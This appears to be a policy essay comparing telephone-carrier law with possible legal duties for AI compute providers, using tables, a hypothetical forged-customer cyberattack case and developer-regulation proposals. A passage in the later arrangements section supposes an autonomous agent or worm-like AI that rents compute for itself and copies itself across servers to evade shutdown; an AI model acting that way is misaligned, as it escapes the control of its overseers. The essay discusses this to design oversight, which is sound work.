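A phone company delivers the words its customer spoke, while a compute provider's machines use a customer's data to produce a new model. US law's definition of telecommunications and EU law's definition of a mere conduit both require, among other things, that the information be carried unchanged. This weakens any claim that existing law already gives compute providers a carrier's duty to serve or a conduit's immunity.

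But the customer's program makes the change. A provider that rents out standard GPUs contributes no ideas to the model, just as a shop that rents out a lathe does not design the parts that people make on it. This is a good argument against treating the provider as the model's author, though it is weaker if the provider tailors its service to one developer. The argument does not bring computing within the wording of the statutes.

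A more important difference is when the harm occurs. A phone scammer usually does the damage during the call, so the phone company can prevent it by blocking the call. Training an AI model may harm nobody at the time, but someone else may cause harm months later by running the model on another company's computers.

This delay weakens the case for making the provider pay damages, because other people's decisions come between the training and the injury. But it strengthens the case for customer checks and records, since investigators who discover a dangerous model will want to know who trained it and where. It also makes the power to stop a training run more valuable, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and no provider can withdraw every copy.

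Telephone law has dealt with delayed harm before. Racing news did no harm as it passed over the wires, and some of it went lawfully to newspapers, but Congress let the police have a line cut because of what bookmakers did with the news afterward. Bookmakers' use of race results was predictable, whereas even a developer may not know during training what its model will be able to do. A law that depended on predicting a model's later use would be much harder to enforce than one that required a license for training runs above a certain size.

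### Few customers and long jobs

A national phone company has millions of customers and knows little about most of them. Very few companies can afford the largest AI training runs, so a compute provider can investigate each of these customers thoroughly. But an identity check is almost useless for the most famous customers, because the provider already knows who they are, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. A regulator would learn more from records of what such a customer does with the machines. Identity checks are more useful when an unfamiliar company suddenly wants 5,000 chips.

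Much of the world's AI compute is held by companies other than the best-known AI developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is about twice what the five leading developers were using, although buyers had not yet installed all of those chips. Companies use much of the rest for ordinary commercial work. Meta, for example, probably used about half of its AI chips for purposes such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show.

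The FCC's proposed rules on customer checks would suit this mix of customers fairly well, because they would require more from high-volume callers than from other customers. A compute law could require a few details from a student renting one GPU and full ownership details from a company renting thousands.

A duty to serve is harder to apply when a provider has few customers, because large contracts are hard to compare, but the duty is also more valuable. A developer that needs 100,000 chips has few sellers to choose from, so an arbitrary refusal could harm the developer more than it would harm someone who wants one server.

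A clearer advantage for compute providers is that they have more time to investigate customers. A phone call ends before anyone can hold a hearing about it, but a large training run lasts for weeks, and the customer arranges the machines long before it starts. Anthropic arranges its computing power 12 to 18 months before it is available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A provider could spend months investigating such a customer before service begins, while a phone company that took months to approve a new business line would lose the customer.

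A training run may be more fairly compared to a telephone line than to a call. Some bookmakers kept their lines for years, and the gambling law gave them time to sue before they lost service. On that comparison, the law of disconnection fits training quite well.

A duty that applied only to a single long training run would miss most of a developer's computing. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A finished model can write a scam message in seconds, so a provider that had to prevent such messages would have no more time than a phone company has to block a robocall.

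### What an inspector could learn

An agent who taps a suspect's phone can understand what is said, but an agent who opens a model's files finds billions of numbers and cannot tell by reading them whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The training data and code may offer clues, but even the model's developers usually have to test it to find out what it can do. This weakens the case for copying CALEA's duty to intercept, because customers would lose their privacy and the government might still not learn what their models can do.

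Wiretaps can also reveal little, since suspects talk in code or use encrypted apps. The police can still learn a lot from the numbers a suspect dials, so CALEA's duty to supply identifying information carries over to compute providers even if the duty to intercept does not.

An inspector who has a copy of a model can keep asking it new questions, which is impossible with a recorded conversation. But the inspector would need suitable machines, skilled staff and a copy of what may be the developer's most valuable property. Making the developer test the model under supervision would be safer than making the compute provider hand it over.

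### Developers that supply themselves

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centers, so no separate company can check Google's identity, report its training or refuse to serve it. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers in December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range | Main source of compute |
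|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent, Meta, with perhaps a tenth rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | In-house |

The middle estimates total about 6.1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of their hardware, used about 48% of that. The other three developers supplied nearly all of their own compute. Because the ranges are wide, it is safest to say that about half of the leading developers' compute came from another company.

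For the other half, a duty to know the customer or to serve everyone alike has little meaning. Telephone law has a similar gap, since CALEA exempts private networks.

Heim and colleagues would close the gap by treating a developer as its parent company's customer, so that a company could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. This seems practical, because large companies already track how they divide their machines. Epoch AI notes that Alphabet, Google's parent, has said about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Google could report DeepMind's usage in the same form as an outside customer's. But because Google would be reporting on itself, it would have less reason to be frank than a cloud company reporting on an outside customer, so the government would need its own inspectors.

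A law that covered outside customers but not a provider's own use of its computers would have odd results. According to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which Willison quotes, the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity there to Anthropic. Under such a law, SpaceX would have to keep records of Anthropic's training but not of its own in the same data center. The law would also give every developer a reason to buy its own machines.

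Anthropic is moving to an arrangement between renting from a cloud company and owning everything. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases computing equipment for dedicated sites, while partners find the land and power and manage the buildings (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The first site opened in 2026. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but it had signed leases for later years totaling about $321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. The investment firms Macquarie and GIC will own some of its new US data centers and charge it rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*).

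These deals divide a cloud company's job among several companies. One may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may employ the people who run the site. If a law regulated "the provider" without defining it, each company could say the term meant one of the others. Lawmakers could give the duty to disconnect machines to the company that runs the site, because its staff have physical access to them. The duty to keep usage records would fit Anthropic better, since it decides what the chips do.

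### Moving or splitting the work

A phone scammer abroad can reach Americans only through an American network, where the FCC has some control. But an AI developer can train a model in another country and offer it to Americans over the internet, which weakens every duty on compute providers that a customer might want to avoid. Heim and colleagues think that oversight of these providers can succeed only if many countries adopt it, because AI work would otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

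Moving a large training run is slow, however, because the customer has to find another data center with tens of thousands of free chips, and developers reserve that capacity more than a year ahead. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Congress could apply a duty to their data centers at home and abroad. The November 2026 export rule also covers foreign owners, because it applies to the American chips they buy. The United States could therefore probably keep most of the largest runs under its law for some years, but not work that needs only one server.

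A developer can also use several providers at once. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among four families of chips and several cloud companies, which makes it less dependent on any one of them, as Forlini explains. Each supplier therefore sees only part of what Anthropic does. Inference is easy to divide because each copy of a model can answer questions without the others. A single training run is harder to divide because its chips have to keep exchanging results, and Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large runs needed chips in one place.

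Phone companies deal with traffic that crosses several networks. Traceback follows a call from one company to the next, and under CALEA a carrier that loses access to a suspect's mobile call must tell the government which company now has it. Carriers can do this because they hand calls to each other, but two cloud companies that serve the same developer may have no contact and may not know how much the developer rents from the other.

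Egan and Heim want providers to work together to catch customers who evade a threshold this way, and ask the government to explain what competitors may tell each other without breaking antitrust law. It would be better for each provider to report to a government agency, which could add up the figures. Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could learn about its business from its computing needs. If the suppliers shared that information with each other, each would learn even more.

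### Four arrangements

The four cases below differ mainly in who runs the machines and who deals with the people using the model.

In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a data center campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese company SoftBank, will own and operate the campus, and the first 800 megawatts of capacity should be ready in 2028, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). A duty to serve everyone makes no sense for a campus with one tenant, and a duty to identify customers would add little because SB Energy already knows who its tenant is. The duty in the gambling law fits best. SB Energy would have to disconnect OpenAI on official notice, without judging the accusation itself.

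It would be unwise to rely on SB Energy to investigate OpenAI, because SB Energy could lose the only customer for an enormous site. Losing a bookmaker would matter far less to a large phone company. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant replaces it, but that promise might not apply if the government shut the campus down. A landlord that controls only the building and its power also could not stop illegal training without stopping the public's use of OpenAI's models running there. OpenAI would therefore need a separate duty to keep records and to be able to stop a single training run.

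A landlord that also owns the computers is in a different position. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's own AI chips at the end of 2025, and Amazon is widely reported to have built it for Anthropic. Amazon can measure how much work those chips are doing. A duty like CALEA's, to have identifying information ready for a lawful request, would suit Amazon there.

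A metered cluster, which many customers rent by the hour, is the closest of the four to telephone service. The originating provider's duty to know its customers fits it best, with stricter checks for customers who want more chips. A duty to serve would also work, because the provider publishes its prices and a regulator could compare how it treats similar customers. The duty to know customers would let the provider turn away a company that refused to say who owned it, while the duty to serve would stop it from rejecting a startup just for competing with the provider's own product. If every chip were in use, the provider could fairly tell a new customer to wait, as long as it did not let its favorites go first.

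The third arrangement, hosting a customer's finished model, comes in two forms. Suppose a startup has trained a chatbot that gives legal advice. If the startup rents machines and runs the chatbot itself, the startup holds the users' accounts, and the cloud company resembles a wholesale carrier that passes on another company's calls. The cloud company should know who the startup is, act on official notices about it, and cut it off if it keeps serving criminals, but the cloud company should not have to identify each person who uses the chatbot.

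In the other form, the cloud company sells access to the model itself, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic's models. Epoch AI estimates that such sales accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The developer may lack operational control over the machines involved, and the cloud company has the account with the user. This puts the cloud company in the originating provider's position, so the duties to know the customer and to stop unlawful use fit it directly. A law that covered only rented infrastructure would not cover this business, because the customer is buying a finished application.

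The last case is a small server that runs an autonomous agent, an AI system that works through a long task by itself, using programs and websites much as a person would. The agent may need very little computing power of its own because it can send requests to a model running elsewhere, so a threshold meant for large training runs would not cover it. If it starts attacking other computers or defrauding people, the harm is more like that of a robocall campaign, since it costs little to cause, happens fast and may come from an account opened the same day.

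Egan and Heim consider an AI model that spreads from machine to machine like a computer worm and tries to acquire more compute. They would require providers to confirm that every customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI system could not rent machines for itself. This check would stop an agent that gave no believable identity, but not one that used its owner's account or a stolen name.

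The robocall duties of traceback and blocking fit the agent better. Under them, the server's provider would have to tell investigators within 24 hours who opened the account, and stop the server quickly once the provider had good evidence of an attack. Several days' notice, which bookmakers received, would give the agent time to copy itself to other servers. California's procedure for dangerous cases is a better model because a magistrate can approve an immediate cut-off.

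Shutting down one server may not stop an agent that already has copies elsewhere. If all the copies depend on a model that a company runs, that company can stop them by refusing their requests, so it needs the same duty as the server's provider. If the agent's owner instead downloaded the model and runs it on rented chips, investigators would have to find each copy and ask its provider to shut it down.

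## Neutral carriage or answerable service: the regimes compared

No single telephone duty suits every way of selling computing power. The regimes also treat compliant companies very differently. The cloud identity rule in the table is the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which never took effect.

| Regime | Trigger | What the provider must know | What it must do | Protection in return | Penalty | Who reviews a mistake |
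|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve (sections 201–202) | A reasonable request | Nothing about the customer's messages | Serve without unreasonable discrimination | Usually no liability for what customers say | $6,000 per offense and $300 a day for knowing discrimination, plus damages | FCC or a federal court |
| Gambling lines (section 1084(d)) | Written notice from a law enforcement agency | Only what is in the notice | Warn the customer, then disconnect | No damages for complying | None in the section itself | A court, if the customer sues |
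| CALEA | Being a carrier, then a lawful wiretap order | Which calls are the suspect's | Build the ability to intercept, and use it when ordered | Safe harbor for following an industry standard | Up to $10,000 a day, if a court imposes it | A court, or the FCC on costs and standards |
| Robocall rules | A new or renewing customer, an official notice or a traceback | Who the customer is | Screen customers, answer tracebacks within 24 hours, block illegal calls | No liability for reasonable mistakes in blocking | Fines, or exclusion from the network | FCC, then a jury if the company refuses to pay a fine |
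| US copyright law (section 512 and *Cox*) | Notice or knowledge of infringement | Nothing it has to search for | Remove stored copies and drop repeat infringers, to keep the safe harbor | Safe harbor, and no contributory liability without intent | Damages | A court |
| EU hosting rules | Knowledge of illegal content, or an official order | Nothing it has to search for | Remove the content quickly and give the customer reasons | No liability for stored information | Possible liability under other laws | A court |
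| Cloud identity rule (proposed) | A foreign customer opens an account | Who the customer is | Keep records and report very large training runs | Exemption from identity checks for good security practices | None yet | Commerce Department |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | "Knowledge" that a data center will supply a lot of computing power to a company from China or another listed place | Who owns the customer | Get a license first | None | For a foreign data center, mainly the loss of future chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |

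Providers generally get the most protection where they have the least to decide. A phone company that disconnects a bookmaker on official notice is not liable for damages, because the police made the accusation and a court can correct it. A phone company that screens new customers has to use its own judgment, and the FCC may fine it when that judgment turns out badly. A chip exporter has to work out who really owns a data center's customer, and has no safe harbor even if it tries to do so.

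### A rented cluster and a cyberattack

Suppose a company calling itself Corvane asks a reseller for 20,000 H100 chips for ten weeks, supposedly for drug research. Its forged incorporation papers give an address in Delaware. The reseller gets the chips from a large cloud company in Virginia, which never deals with Corvane. Corvane trains a model that is very good at breaking into networks, copies it to machines abroad and closes its account. Four months later, criminals use the model to shut down a chain of hospitals.

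At $2 per chip per hour, the rent costs about $67 million, so Corvane must be a well-funded organization. At 40% of the chips' top speed, the training takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the figure in Biden's order. Using a middleman is realistic. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

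If lawmakers had extended the telephone rules to compute, the robocall rules would offer the best chance of stopping Corvane before the rental. The reseller is in the originating provider's position, so it would have to know its customer. Under the FCC's April proposal, it would also have to compare the papers with outside records and look for evidence of a real business. Even a convincing forged certificate would probably not match Delaware's company register. The cloud company would have to check only the reseller.

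The 2024 cloud proposal would help less, because it covered foreign customers and Corvane claimed to be American. The November 2026 rule appears not to cover machines in Virginia. If the cluster were in Japan and a Chinese company secretly owned Corvane, the order would be about 26 times the rule's threshold. Someone would then need a license, but only if they had "knowledge" of the Chinese owner, and good forgeries might keep them from finding out.

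A law like CALEA would make the cloud company install the means to measure Corvane's usage. The gambling, copyright and EU hosting rules would require nothing at this stage, because their duties start only when the company receives a notice or an order, or learns of illegal activity. A duty to serve would help Corvane, at least until somebody noticed the forgery and had a just ground for refusing to serve Corvane.

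During the ten weeks, the cloud company could probably tell that 20,000 chips were training a model, but no regime would require it to report this to the government unprompted. Biden's reporting duty came closest, but it covered only foreign customers and larger runs. Under the CALEA-style law, officials could demand the measurements if they had legal authority, though so far they would have no reason to ask. A notice modeled on the gambling law could stop the training only if another law made it illegal. Until then, a duty to serve would require the company to keep the machines running.

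A Corvane employee might warn the cloud company in the sixth week. If courts applied the reasoning of *Cox* outside copyright, the cloud company could ignore the warning without becoming liable for the attack. An EU host would have to tell the police if the warning suggested a crime that threatened lives, but would not have to stop the training. A traceback request would produce an answer within 24 hours, but the answer would contain a false name.

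Morrison Foerster explains that if the cluster were in Japan and its renter handed it to a Chinese company partway through the rental, the November rule could apply even to an operator that took no part in the original export.

After the attack, a power to disconnect would be useless because the model is on other machines, so investigators would need records. The records required under the cloud identity proposal would include payment details and login IP addresses, which might lead to Corvane's owners even though its name was false. Under an exact copy of CALEA, investigators would have only whatever records the cloud company had saved for billing.

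The hospitals would probably lose a suit against the cloud company under the reasoning of *Cox* or *Taamneh*, because the company provided an ordinary service and did not intend the attack. A negligence claim against the reseller would be stronger. In Europe, the hosting exemption would cover the files on the provider's disks, but it may not cover the computation. A regulator using the robocall rules could fine the reseller for poor screening or tell cloud companies to stop supplying it.

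If the cluster had been abroad, the Commerce Department could deny its operator future chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also plans to consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion of its rule, but nothing would get the model back. The November rule even removed an export classification for model weights, part of a Biden-era rule that the government had never enforced.

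### Whether a neutral provider can have duties

Telephone carriers police their customers in some ways and otherwise stay out of their affairs. They can do both because their duty to serve forbids only *unreasonable* distinctions. For example, a carrier that refuses a customer for hiding its identity treats nobody unfairly if it asks the same questions of everyone in a similar position.

The FCC allowed call blocking by changing its view of what was reasonable, without any change to section 201. Compute has no regulator that could adjust a duty to serve in this way, so Congress would have to write the exceptions itself or create an agency to do it.

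Companies can also have one kind of obligation without the other. Broadband providers have to build in wiretap capability but no longer have a common carrier's duty to serve. Lawmakers could therefore require cloud companies to check their customers without making them common carriers.

Some duties conflict with neutrality. If a cloud company had to pay for all the harm its customers caused, it would turn away customers that looked risky, such as a startup with no history. A vague duty to prevent "dangerous" uses would have much the same effect, because the provider would have to decide what was dangerous. Candeub describes carriers as receiving relief from liability in return for serving everyone. That arrangement is easier to combine with specific checks than with unlimited liability.

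A provider may also fear that keeping the required records will give it knowledge that makes it liable. A statute could address this by stating that a provider does not lose its protection from liability solely because it keeps the records, much as EU law protects hosts that search for illegal content in good faith.

### Neutral carriage

A compute provider can find out who is renting its chips and how many they use without opening any files. Telling good uses from bad is harder, because a chip does the same kind of arithmetic for a real drug company as for Corvane, and only someone who studies the customer's files has much hope of seeing the difference. This difficulty is one argument for treating compute as neutral carriage. It counts against a duty to inspect customers' work, but not against identity checks or usage records.

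Supporters can also say that the attackers caused the harm. This is a good reason not to make the cloud company pay damages, but a poor reason to excuse it from keeping records.

The best argument for neutral carriage is that providers would abuse the power to judge their customers. Microsoft already puts its own products ahead of Azure's customers when chips are short, and Musk wants to be able to take machines back from a rival whose AI does harm. A neutral provider would need an official order before cutting off a customer, and the customer could challenge the order.

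Neutrality would not keep computing power widely available, however. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an interview with Dylan Patel, discusses a forecast that the two companies will control most of the world's usable compute because they can outbid everyone else. A provider that sold to the highest bidder would be neutral and would help make the forecast come true. Ensuring that startups also get chips would require an additional rule for allocating them.

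### Answerability for customers' conduct

Under the opposite position, providers would pay for harm their customers cause. Supporters argue that the threat of damages would make providers careful, since they take the customers' money and control the machines. In the Corvane case, though, the cloud company never dealt directly with the customer, and the attack took place months later on other machines. It could have chosen a better reseller, but could have done little else without reading customers' files.

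Compensation is a more persuasive reason. The hospitals may never find the attackers, and a large cloud company could afford to pay. But if the company had to pay even when it had been careful, it would in effect be insuring the public against its customers' crimes. It would pass the cost on to all its customers, refuse those it knew least about, and perhaps insist on inspecting the work of the rest.

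Supporters could answer by limiting liability to careless providers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoring such a rule for AI companies. Companies that "fail to exercise reasonable care" would pay for the harms they cause in proportion to their fault, even if they had obeyed AI regulations. If lawmakers applied this rule to compute, a reseller that never checked Delaware's register would owe part of the damages, and a careful cloud company would owe nothing.

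That is fairer, but a provider could not know in advance how much care was enough. The hospitals might also win against the reseller and find that it had no money. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by specifying the minimum checks and requiring anyone who resells large clusters to carry insurance.

### Open access with duties above a threshold

A mixed system would require providers to serve small customers on equal terms, after asking for only a few details. For customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, providers would check identity and ownership, keep usage records, and stop a training run if a court ordered it. Heim and colleagues support duties like these for large customers.

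The system assumes that the most dangerous models need a lot of computing power. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss Corvane's run, but a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover it, since the run would be about five times that size. Anthropic proposed mandatory safety tests for models above the lower threshold in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so any fixed threshold will miss more of them over time.

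Lawmakers could set a low threshold for record keeping, which is cheap, and a higher one for more expensive duties, but they would have to update both. Neither threshold would do much about a criminal who runs a finished model on a few chips, so providers would still need to identify small customers and respond quickly to evidence of an attack.

A second objection is that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Amodei seems to agree. In September 2026 he suggested either limiting the compute used for research on AI capabilities or blocking models that became too capable without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that he now prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making models safer rather than just slowing them down.

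Capability is a better reason than compute to stop a model, but a cloud company can't measure capability from a bill, while it can count chips. The provider could therefore use a compute threshold to choose which customers to investigate, and the government could use tests of those customers' models to decide which ones to block. This division also keeps the provider from judging a competitor's model, as long as Congress creates an agency able to do it.

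### Duties on AI developers instead

The last position would regulate the companies that design AI models and leave compute providers mostly alone. A developer knows what data it used, can test its model and can change it. Rules for developers would also cover Google and other developers that own their machines, while rules about compute providers' outside customers would miss them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law of this kind for the most advanced models, with five parts:

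1. Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee.
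4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law would slow the rate at which the whole industry's models become more capable.

None of Amodei's five principles for AI rules is aimed at compute providers, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe them. His request that affects these providers most directly is for the United States to block Chinese remote access to data centers, along with shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The November export rule, which took effect 11 days before he published his essay, already restricts much of this access at overseas data centers. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

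The power to block training would still affect providers. Parekh calls the plan close to a license to train. It would make some training illegal, giving a notice procedure for compute the legal basis it now lacks. If a developer ignored an order to stop, the government would need the data center's operator to turn off the machines.

One criticism of developer duties is that they depend too much on the developers. Amodei's September essay compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly addresses this objection by calling for mandatory rules and a power to block models. Stanton quotes Amodei as writing that no one should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution".

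Even mandatory reports can be incomplete. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The institute thinks this may be partly because it is unclear what the duty covers. A clearer definition would help. A cloud company's usage records would also let a regulator check what a developer had reported about its training, though they could not reveal every incident.

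A developer that does not report at all is the harder problem. Amodei warns that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behave safely. Corvane would not have filed a risk assessment or invited evaluators into its offices. Congress could make unregistered training a crime, but the government would still have to detect it, and the reseller and the cloud company were the only businesses with an obvious chance to notice.
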